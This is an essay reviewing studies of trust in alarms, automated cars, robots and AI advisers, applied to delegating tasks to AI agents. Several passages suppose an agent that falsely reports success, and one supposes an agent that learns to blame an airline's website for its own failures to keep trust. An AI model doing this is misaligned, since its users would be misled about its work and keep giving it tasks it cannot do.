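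Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, and many of these alerts are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed radar data around 495 real alerts in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009). Overall, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. In a conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens and colleagues found that higher false alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft actually getting too close.

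The probable reason is that controllers did not depend on the alerts. They watch the traffic themselves and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A controller who already knows where both aircraft are heading can dismiss a false alert almost at once. Dixon's students could check too, but their gauge took effort to read and they had to control a ball at the same time. This comparison suggests that people tolerate false alarms better when they can quickly check whether an alarm is true.

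Using other field data, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft in cruise were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Wickens and colleagues.

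*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African airspace. It warns that controllers may start to ignore alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as the system's other alarms.

Users of agents are only sometimes in the controllers' position. The traveller can tell immediately that a question about an aisle seat is needless, but a user whose coding agent requests approval to run an unfamiliar command may have no quick way to judge the request. Fatigue can also take a different form. A person tired of an alarm ignores it, but ignoring an agent's request for approval holds up the task, so a tired user is more likely to click "yes".

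### From alarms to agents' questions

The voice in Dixon's experiment could say only "one", but an agent's question has content, so the user can judge each question separately. Ten needless questions about seats might therefore harm her response to a question about a cancelled return flight less than ten false alarms would harm her response to the next alarm. However, reading and answering a question takes longer than responding to an alarm, so a needless question may waste more of her time.

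An alert's content can also direct attention to the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues tested this with professional airport screeners, using a simulated system that marked possible explosives on X-ray images of bags. Sometimes the system gave a miscue, marking a harmless area in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. The system was correct on 91% of images, which is realistic for current equipment, but screeners missed more knives when it gave miscues. The 2025 paper on train operation cites this experiment as a case in which a system's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust in the system. An agent that asks about the seat while the payment is failing could have the same effect, because its user may assume that only the seat is in doubt.

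The largest difference between these experiments and work with agents is how quickly people learned of errors. In Dixon's experiment, a coloured flash revealed every mistake within 30 seconds, and the students knew in advance that the miss-prone aid would miss some failures. Their reliance on it fell, which shows how people react to misses they know about. A user may discover an agent's silent failure weeks later or never. The students caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, but an agent's user would therefore probably catch far fewer.

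Error rates differ too. Yamani calls the rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high. An agent that fails on one booking in fifty gives its user little chance to learn how much she can rely on its silence, so she resembles the complacent pilots more than Dixon's students. But agents fail much more often on hard tasks, and the false-alarm experiments may be a better guide to those.

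An alarm also monitors a system separate from itself. When the aid in Dixon's experiment missed a failure, the student could still read the gauge and press the key. An agent reports on its own work, so a single fault can both ruin a booking and cause the agent to report it as successful.

These experiments also measured only part of what matters for delegation. Dixon's students could ignore their aid, but they could not let it press the key for them, restrict it to easy trials or replace it with another. A session lasted about 40 minutes. The traveller, by contrast, can let her agent spend $500 without asking, require approval for every purchase or stop using it, and she may change that choice over months.

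## Experiments with automated cars and robots

Automated cars and robots, like AI agents but unlike alarms, report on their own work, and people can usually take the task back from them. Most of the car experiments concern conditional automation, in which the car steers, brakes and overtakes while the driver watches a video or plays a game. The driver must resume control when the car issues a take-over request. The first such car went on sale in 2022, as Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) note in *How Can I Trust You?* All the driving experiments described here used simulators, so a failure could startle the drivers but not hurt them.

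### Take-over requests and announced malfunctions

Johannes Kraus, who devised the Three Stages of Trust, ran two studies with colleagues at Ulm University in which they measured trust many times during a single drive. In the first, 31 people rode along a simulated motorway while playing Tetris on a tablet. Each of the seven times the car overtook automatically, the researchers then paused the simulation and asked the drivers to rate their trust in the car. Everyone received one take-over request early in the drive and another at the end. Between the two requests, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them.

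The second study had 47 participants and no take-over requests. The researchers told 23 of them that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop. These drivers also experienced a malfunction during practice. The other 24 learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. The car then malfunctioned for about half of each group.

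The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Event | Drivers | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First take-over request | 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first study | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second request, no earlier malfunction | 15 | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
| Second request, earlier malfunction | 16 | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |
| Malfunction without advance information | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
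| Malfunction with advance information | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell by about a quarter of a point after the first request and by more than half a point after a malfunction, but recovered by the next rating in both cases. After all seven manoeuvres, drivers who had experienced a malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who hadn't.

After the second request, trust fell and didn't recover, whether or not the car had malfunctioned earlier. Repeated requests could also reduce trust in agents, which may escalate many times in a week. But the researchers took only one more rating after that request, so trust might have recovered later. They collected that rating with a longer set of questions, which they suspected had made some drivers more critical earlier in the drive. They also cite a previous study that found no permanent decline.

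Drivers with advance information showed no significant dip in trust after the malfunction. Hearing about the car's weakness didn't significantly lower their trust at the start either (5.19, against 5.33 for the others). However, the groups were very small, and Kraus and colleagues tested each group's dip separately without testing whether the two dips differed. The informed drivers had also received both an explanation and a practice malfunction, and either could have helped. The explanation may have helped more than the practice, because every driver in the first study had practised with a malfunction without hearing a reason for it, and their trust still dipped.

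In each of these malfunctions, the car showed a warning, sounded a signal, switched on its indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The two studies are therefore evidence about escalation, including the loss of trust it can cause when a system works exactly as designed. They can't show what would have happened if the malfunctions had been silent.

### Whether drivers act on a request

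Whether a driver acts on a take-over request may depend on how accurate the car's other messages have been. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested this in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. Thirty drivers each travelled with a small humanoid robot that described events on the road and asked them to take over when necessary. Everything the robot said was accurate for half the drivers, while one in three pieces of information was wrong for the other half.

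Drivers with the inaccurate robot took 2.45 seconds on average to resume control, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. At 130 km/h, the highest speed limit in the simulation, a car travels about 33 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. The researchers think the slower group spent that time looking at the road for confirmation. Dixon's students seem to have done something similar when they looked at the gauge before answering an alert. The two groups' answers to a trust questionnaire didn't differ significantly, so researchers using only the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

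Each driver made two trips. The robot volunteered its reasons on the first trip and gave them only when asked on the second. On the second trip, drivers with the inaccurate robot complied with fewer take-over requests than those with the accurate one. On the first trip, there was no significant difference. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the volunteered explanations led drivers to trust an unreliable robot too much. But every driver made the trips in the same order, so on the first trip they may not yet have learned how unreliable the robot was. Refusals were also rare, at 9 out of 240 requests across both trips.

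The delay is the more convincing result. It suggests that an agent's careless statements can make users slower to respond to its escalations. If the traveller has caught her agent quoting wrong fares, she may check before answering an urgent question about her return flight, even if the information in that question is correct.

### Failures without notice

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) came closer to comparing a silent failure with an open one. Thirty-seven people completed three 12-minute drives while working on a word-search puzzle. In one drive, the car's displays failed to show the turn signals as it overtook another vehicle, a fault similar to one that had led to a Tesla recall. In another, a ransomware message on the screen addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. Nothing went wrong in the remaining drive. The car drove properly every time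 and never prompted anyone to take over.

Six drivers took control after the missing turn signals, which were the harder failure to notice, and nine did after the ransomware message. This difference was not significant. However, significantly more drivers took their eyes off the road to return to their puzzle after the missing turn signals (32) than after the ransomware message (24).

The researchers say their results support their hypothesis that the explicit failure would damage trust more. The puzzle result fits this, but the questionnaire result doesn't, since situational trust scores didn't differ significantly between the three drives. Drivers who took control reported lower trust than those who left the car to drive, but this compares different people who met the same failure, so it can't show which failure damaged trust more.

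Only one of the six drivers who took control after the silent failure reported noticing the missing turn signals. The other five may have sensed that something was wrong without knowing what, since nobody took control in the drive without a failure. Payre and colleagues suggest that the lack of information from the car made drivers less comfortable in a demanding situation.

The two failures also differed in much more than whether the driver was notified. A ransomware message threatens the driver's money and personal data, and might make her wonder who controls the car, while a missing symbol on a screen is a small fault. A cleaner experiment would use the same broken turn signals in both drives and tell the driver about them in only one.

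One driver crashed about four seconds after seeing the ransomware message and taking control. The automation had been driving safely, so taking over made things worse. An agent could do similar harm if it reports an alarming problem without telling the user whether she needs to act. For example, a traveller who reads "payment error" might cancel a booking that had gone through.

Ebinger and colleagues studied a much more serious failure that also came without warning. Their 40 participants watched YouTube videos while the car drove. In the final drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the participants and late for the other half. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked participants aloud how much they trusted the system at that moment.

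Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. The researchers analysed recovery only in the 20 drivers who had the early failure. These drivers' trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered fully. They watched the road more after the car failed, then returned to their videos.

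Trust took longer to recover than to fall. The simple equation in Lee and See's feedback loop adjusts trust at a single rate, so it would need separate rates for increases and decreases to fit this pattern. Ebinger and colleagues think an unexpected failure immediately undermines a driver's understanding of the car, and that the driver then needs time to form a new one.

The car did not alert drivers to the swerves, but anyone who looked up could see them. Drivers could also see when the car was back in its lane, and every further minute of steady driving gave them a reason to trust it again. A user whose agent has falsely reported success rarely has such good evidence unless she checks its later work. Her trust might therefore recover more slowly than a driver's, or it might recover without good reason because she has stopped checking.

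The same participants had earlier completed a low-risk drive and a high-risk one with heavy rain, slight swerves within the lane and money at stake. Average trust was 5.7 out of 7 in the low-risk drive and 3.8 in the high-risk one, and the average number of manual take-overs rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Dizon's students, by contrast, were about as willing to delegate risky operations as safe ones. Perhaps people adjust more readily to a danger they can see than to one they have to infer from a word such as "delete". But the high-risk drive combined several changes, and the swerves were also evidence that the car was less reliable, so risk alone may not explain the difference between the drives.

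### Robots that admit their mistakes

A better test of notice keeps the failure the same and changes only the system's response to it, as Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) did in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Fifty-four people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, in one of three ways. In a grasping failure, its gripper didn't close properly, and the arm moved as if placing a piece it hadn't picked up. In a planning failure, it put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged. In a freeze, it stopped for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper and then carried on.

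Each participant saw three different responses, one after each failure.

| Response | What the robot said | Who could correct a grasping or planning failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing | The participant, if she noticed it |
| Vague admission | That something might have gone wrong, with an apology and a request to make any fixes needed | The participant |
| Full diagnosis | What it had done wrong, with an apology | The robot |

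Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failure, and 5.69 after the first failure. After a grasping or planning failure, participants trusted the robot significantly more if it admitted the problem than if it continued as though nothing had happened. Trust was about as high after a vague admission as after a full diagnosis. When the robot froze, its response made no significant difference to trust.

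The full diagnosis had no clear advantage, which is surprising because the robot also corrected its own grasping and planning failures in that condition. The experiment had 54 participants, so it could have missed a modest advantage. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier study by LeMasurier and colleagues, in which detailed explanations restored more trust than generic acknowledgements.

Participants' comments suggest one reason why even a vague admission helped. When the robot said nothing, they didn't know what to do next. One recalled being "very lost and unsure whether to help or not", and another, who had seen a planning failure, thought they might be misreading the puzzle themselves. The vague admission made it clear that the robot had a problem and that the participant could step in. Some people liked solving the problem together, but others thought the robot should have dealt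 with it alone. A user whose agent hands back a half-finished task might react either way.

Participants in this experiment could see the robot's empty gripper, so a silent robot that carried on looked both faulty and unaware of its fault. The researchers had also told them in advance that the robot could detect some of its mistakes, which may have made its silence more disappointing. By contrast, when an agent falsely reports success, the user sees only a confirmation message. The experiment is good evidence that a system should report errors its user will notice anyway. It is much weaker evidence about errors the user would otherwise miss, because in those cases the report itself reveals the failure.

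The freeze is perhaps the closest to such an error, because many participants took it for normal processing time. Telling them that it was a fault didn't increase their trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their discussion that admitting a freeze reduced trust, but their tests found no significant difference. If the reduction is real, a designer who cares only about trust scores would have a reason not to disclose small faults.

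The pattern of failures may also matter. Some participants saw the robot fail in the same way three times, and others saw it fail in three different ways. Trust didn't differ significantly between these groups, but after the second failure people rated the robot as less intelligent if it had failed in a new way. People may take a repeated fault as a sign of one broken part and varied faults as a sign that the whole system is unreliable. The researchers also conclude that trust falls more sharply when a severe failure follows a mild one, but their evidence is weak because the interaction they tested between the severity of one failure and the next was not significant.

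People can come to trust a system that keeps making mistakes if they learn what to expect from it. Tabatabaei and colleagues mention a study in which professional dancers worked with an unpredictable robot and trusted it more as they learned to anticipate its movements. They also mention logistics workers whose trust in an imperfect planning system grew once they could predict its suggestions and adjust them.

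Several experiments suggest that people prefer robots that try to fix their own mistakes. In *REX* (2024), people trusted a robot more and were more satisfied with it when it attempted a repair and explained it than when it did nothing. They valued even repairs that only partly completed the task. Every repair came with an explanation, so the comparison with inaction can't separate the effect of the repair from that of the explanation. Lane and colleagues, as summarised by Tabatabaei and colleagues, found that robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval.

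This last result seems to be evidence against asking the user before every correction, but it probably applies best to mistakes that are easy to undo. If a robot misplaces a puzzle piece again, someone can move it, but an agent that buys a second ticket to correct its first mistake may leave the traveller with two tickets she can't use.

### Showing confidence while the robot works

A system can also show how confident it is while it works, instead of waiting until something goes wrong. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. Participants guided a remote robot along a set path and could change how much of the driving it did by itself. The robot's reliability dropped at certain points. Participants' pay depended partly on how quickly they finished and how many objects they hit, so they had a reason to give the robot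 control at the right times.

Twelve people worked without a display of the robot's confidence and 16 worked with one. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that the display made no difference to trust. It improved how people divided control between themselves and the robot, but it also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often.

Participants thus delegated better without trusting the robot more. Measuring only trust would have made the display seem useless. Similarly, a well-timed expression of doubt from an AI agent could be valuable even if users' opinion of the agent stays the same, as long as they use that doubt to decide which tasks to keep. However, the experiment was small, and participants without the display were 37 on average, while those with it were 22, so age may explain some of the difference in how they used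 the robot.

According to Grantome's summary of the wider research project, status feedback can improve trust in a robot but increases the operator's workload. The slides also report the increase in workload, but their finding on trust differs, perhaps because the summary covers several experiments.

Yanco recommends showing feedback only when the robot is failing. That would reduce the burden on the operator, but a blank display would then be reassuring only if the robot could reliably detect its own failures.

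The experiment also found that an early drop in reliability affected trust differently from a later one, whereas Ebinger and colleagues found that timing made no difference. The way researchers add up trust ratings may explain some of these conflicts. Suppose trust is steady at 6, falls to 4 after a failure, and then rises by half a point at each rating until it returns to 6. An early failure lowers the total of all the ratings by 5 points (2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5). A failure just before the final rating lowers it by only 2, because the measurements end before trust recovers. The early failure then looks more harmful, even though trust fell by the same amount. A single questionnaire at the end instead makes a late failure look more harmful, because it is still fresh in people's minds while an early one has had time to fade. Desai and colleagues warned that questionnaires after the task can hide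 the effect of early failures.

Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the ratings immediately before and after each failure. End-of-month satisfaction surveys about agents have the same issue. A hidden failure that the user discovered that morning may largely determine her answer, while one she discovered three weeks earlier may barely affect it, regardless of whether she changed the agent's permissions at the time.

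### Apologies, explanations and promises

Once a user knows about a failure, the system's next message can affect how much trust it regains. Robotics researchers call this trust repair. The messages in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) illustrate the main types. After delivering an item to the wrong room, a robot might give a short explanation: "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." It might instead describe a smudge on its cameras and say that a staff member has cleaned the lens. It might also apologise and promise that the mistake won't happen again, without giving a cause. A robot can also deny responsibility.

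Denying a failure is usually the least effective way to repair trust. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment with repeated failures in which apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well and denials consistently worked worst. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), denial can be worse than not attempting repair at all. If the traveller finds that she has no seat and her agent, when asked, insists that the booking exists, the denial gives her a second reason to distrust it.

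The evidence on what a robot should blame for its failures is less consistent. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot sometimes departed from a person's instructions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it blamed a lack of integrity. But *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust can be higher when a robot apologises and accepts blame than when it denies blame. The two findings are compatible if people want a system to take responsibility for its mistakes but judge it more favourably when something else actually caused the failure.

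An agent designed to maximise trust might therefore learn to blame the airline's website for every failure. When the agent was at fault, this would harm the user, who would keep giving it tasks it couldn't do. Experiments on trust repair usually count a larger recovery of trust as a better result, but a message can restore more trust than a system's performance justifies, as the explanations did for Dzindolet's students.

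Messages also have a limited effect on trust. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports that apologies, promises and additional information after a failure can help restore trust if the timing is right. In the experiment with repeated failures, however, no type of message fully restored people's views of the robot's ability or integrity after three failures. *When Robots Say No* points out that the failures may have been too close together for trust to recover. The drivers in Ebinger's study regained their trust after a period of steady driving, without any apology or explanation. Reliable work after a failure may matter more than anything the system says about it, at least when people can see that the work is reliable.

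In an experiment by Karli and colleagues, cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a robot that promised to do better after a failure gained more trust than one that only explained the failure. But Nesset and colleagues found that when a robot failed again, trust fell further if it had promised to do better than if it had not responded to the first failure. When the robot had made no promise, later failures usually reduced trust less than the first, perhaps because people had already lowered their expectations, which a promise would raise again.

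An agent that has just lost a booking can easily say "this won't happen again", and the traveller may well give it another chance. If nobody has fixed the payment fault, the agent will probably fail the same way again. She would have been better off if it had told her plainly that it can't yet pay on that airline's site.

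## Experiments with AI advisers that express doubt or hand over cases

The robots in those experiments mostly spoke up after something had gone wrong. An AI adviser can warn users earlier, by expressing doubt about its answer or handing the case over to them. Either warning may make users trust the adviser less. A warning helps them only if they get better at accepting the adviser's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

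### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted its answers, half of which were wrong, from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. In one of these three groups, the AI never expressed doubt. In the other two, it expressed doubt on half the questions, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like…").

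| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

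First-person doubt made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. It also made them less willing to use the system, although they rated its ability and integrity about as highly as the other groups did. Impersonal doubt had no significant effect on any of these averages.

People who saw answers with first-person doubt accepted 52% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the group that saw plain answers, but they accepted right answers just as often. This is surprising because the researchers added the doubt without regard to whether an answer was right, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

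Doubt probably prompted people to check. Those in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Sohn, Hong and Park also saw people check citations more after stated doubt, though their pilot study had only six participants. Kim's participants may have become more careful in general, since those in the first-person group were about equally accurate on answers with and without doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes such hedges as reducing acceptance without improving accuracy. That fits the comparison within the first-person group, but not its nine-point improvement over the group that saw plain answers.

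Random doubt probably helped only because the AI was so unreliable. In the impersonal group, a doubt attached to a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, but a doubt attached to a right answer lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. If r is the share of the AI's answers that are right, a randomly placed doubt changes accuracy on average by

15.2(1 − r) − 11.7r

percentage points. The result is positive when r is 50%, as in the experiment, but negative once r exceeds about 57%. For an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each random doubt would cost about nine points of accuracy. This assumes that people would react to a better adviser in the same way, which they might not, but it suggests that careless hedging does more harm as advisers improve.

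An agent that hedges everything could also teach users to ignore expressions of doubt. Most of Kim's participants who saw the system express doubt thought it had trouble answering the question, which is a reason to check the answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, and more people might think so if an agent always hedged.

### What a model knows and what readers infer

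Doubt would be more useful if AI advisers expressed it mainly about answers that were likely to be wrong. Language models have some of the information needed for this, because they assign probabilities to possible answers. Researchers can read these probabilities as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users.

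They had 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the models' own confidence on two measures. Calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

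A user can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. For example, if an adviser is right half the time and she gives every answer a 50% chance of being right, her calibration error is zero but her discrimination is only 0.5. Her average trust matches the adviser's accuracy, but she can't tell which answers to check.

Participants generally overestimated how accurate the models were. They scored about 0.6 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. These models are now old and the gap may have changed, but the experiment shows that a model can have useful information about its errors without conveying it to users.

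Another 179 people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and had explanations of different lengths. They were more confident in an answer when its opening phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, detailed report from an agent could likewise reassure its user without giving better evidence that the task was done.

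Steyvers and colleagues assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence. They later selected the judgements in which the phrase happened to match that confidence, to simulate an adviser whose wording reflects its confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved in this subset. However, no participant used such an adviser, and people might respond differently to its expressions of doubt once they learned that these were informative.

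Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to answer the questions themselves. Matching the model's expressed doubt to its confidence helped them judge its answers but didn't make their own more accurate. They usually knew no more than the model did. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports a similar problem in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose participants struggled with the same cases the AI had low confidence in.

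An AI's stated doubt is therefore most useful to someone who can check its answer. Kim's participants could search the web, and the traveller can open the airline's site. A user who can't read code gains much less from learning that her coding agent is unsure about a change, unless she can ask someone who does read code.

The agent also has to be specific about what it doubts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) points out that most studies have treated uncertainty as a single score or simple phrase. If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then says "I'm fairly sure this is right", the traveller doesn't know which booking to check.

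*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. Learning how the answers turned out should therefore protect users from an adviser that sounds too sure. When failures are silent, users don't learn this, so how confident the agent sounds may influence them more.

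### How much doubt to state

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) measured reliance on answers that began with different phrases, in a simulated trivia task without real model answers. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A model that switches between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could therefore change its user's behaviour even when the switch reflects no difference in certainty.

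In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high doubt. Medium doubt led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low doubt, regardless of how accurate the help was.

An adviser that always sounded moderately unsure would score well, but users couldn't use its tone to decide which answers to check. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of doubt but put accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

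The game may also have favoured medium doubt, since a clue in Codenames can fit several words and moderate confidence is often justified. An agent that has tried to book a flight, however, can find out whether the airline has the reservation, and should do so before it reports to the traveller. Saying "I think I've booked your flight" would be better than falsely reporting success, but worse than checking.

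### Questions that reduce checking

Kim's participants checked more when the AI expressed doubt. Clarifying questions, another form of escalation, led people to check less in an experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Is That Clear?*. They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat, planning a trip to New York or arranging a dinner. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the others immediately.

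Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might be advised to buy one that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements on the same screen.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
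| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. As in Taylor's driving experiment, the two groups behaved differently, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

The questions made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, by similar amounts, so they didn't make people better judges of the assistant's work. Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the answers now matched people's preferences and people asked for fewer changes on those grounds.

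Participants were most likely to accept errors in the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. Those who answered its questions accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They also named the error less often in their requests for changes (23% against 37%). In the smart lock example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock herself, and then recommend one that suited her choice but arrived too late. She could see that it had used her answer, and may have assumed the whole matter was settled.

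The earlier experiment with airport screeners suggested a different danger, that a question about one part of a task would draw attention away from a fault in another. If the traveller's agent asks whether she prefers an early or a late flight on Friday morning, and then books an early one for $190, she may notice that the departure time is right but miss that the price is over her $150 limit. Zheng's results suggest that users also need to check the part the agent asks about.

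Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer that draw on a clarifying question. This seems sensible, since users are least likely to catch errors there. They also suggest distinguishing the requirements the system has checked from the preferences it has followed when showing these to users.

The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a personalised answer, because the same people got both. Participants also didn't have to live with their choices, and someone about to sign a lease would probably read more carefully. Still, the result is relevant to V, the term in the escalation rule for the value of a question's effect on the user's later decisions. A question about preferences can resolve a real ambiguity and still have a negative V if it makes the user check less than she should.

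### When the AI leaves the case to a person

An AI adviser can also pass a case to a person instead of deciding it, which researchers call deferral. The person usually has time to think, unlike a driver who receives a take-over request. Deferral resembles delegation from the AI to the person, and *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared this with delegation from the person to the AI.

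People and an AI classified images, and the AI was better. When the AI could pass images to people, the two together did better than the AI alone, even when those people performed poorly. People didn't benefit from being able to pass images to the AI.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an AI is confident about 70 of 100 images and classifies 65 of them correctly. It gets 15 of the other 30 right, for a total of 80. If it passes those 30 to a person who gets 18 right, the total rises to 83. The person could be less accurate than the AI on the full set and still raise the total, because she only has to do better on the images it is unsure about.

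To delegate well, people need to know which images they are likely to get wrong. Fügener's participants misjudged their own abilities, although they were willing to use the AI and tried to follow a sensible strategy. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a talk abstract that describes three experiments of this kind, adds that the images whose difficulty people misjudged were the hard ones. If people had delegated effectively, they could in theory have outperformed every other arrangement.

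Users of agents face the same difficulty when they decide in advance what to hand over. The traveller may do a complicated fare comparison herself because she feels confident, although her agent would do it better. An agent that escalates well makes such misjudgements less harmful, because the division of work no longer depends only on how she rates her own skill. But the agent must be able to tell reliably when it is likely to fail, which is much harder in a task with many steps than in classifying an image.

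Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used an AI that learned from people's past answers and passed an image to a person when it predicted that the person was more likely than the AI to classify it correctly. Among the 196 participants, one group received such images and knew that the AI had chosen them, a second received them without knowing this, and a third received images chosen at random.

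Both groups with chosen images performed better and were more satisfied with the task than the third group. People and AI together also performed better than either alone. Knowing about the delegation made no difference. The researchers traced the improvement to self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do a task, which rose when they worked on images that suited them.

People's satisfaction with the work therefore depended on the cases they got. An agent may leave its user feeling capable if it hands over decisions she can make easily, such as whether to give up the aisle seat or the early departure. If it hands over only problems that neither of them can solve, she will probably enjoy the job less. But Hemmer's participants rated their satisfaction with the task, and being more satisfied may not have made them trust the AI more.

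### Whether to show the AI's guess

In another experiment, what people knew about a deferral did matter. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Most contain no animal, because heat or wind can trigger the camera. The researchers chose a system that would sort 99% of the photographs itself and defer the rest. They estimated that this would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to three.

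They then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people and asked whether an animal was present. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's guess, or both the note and the guess. The table shows how often people were right. The last column is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No note of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
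| Note that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The note improved accuracy and the guess reduced it. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder because they took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult, but the researchers didn't record response times that could confirm this. This explanation may also account for why the same knowledge made no difference to Hemmer's participants. Their AI handed over images that people were good at, so a warning of difficulty would have helped less.

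The AI's guess did harm because people followed it when it was wrong. When they saw the guess without the note, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and fell by 8.7 on those it had got wrong. The gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the AI's correct classifications without seeing them. They also followed the guess more when they were unsure.

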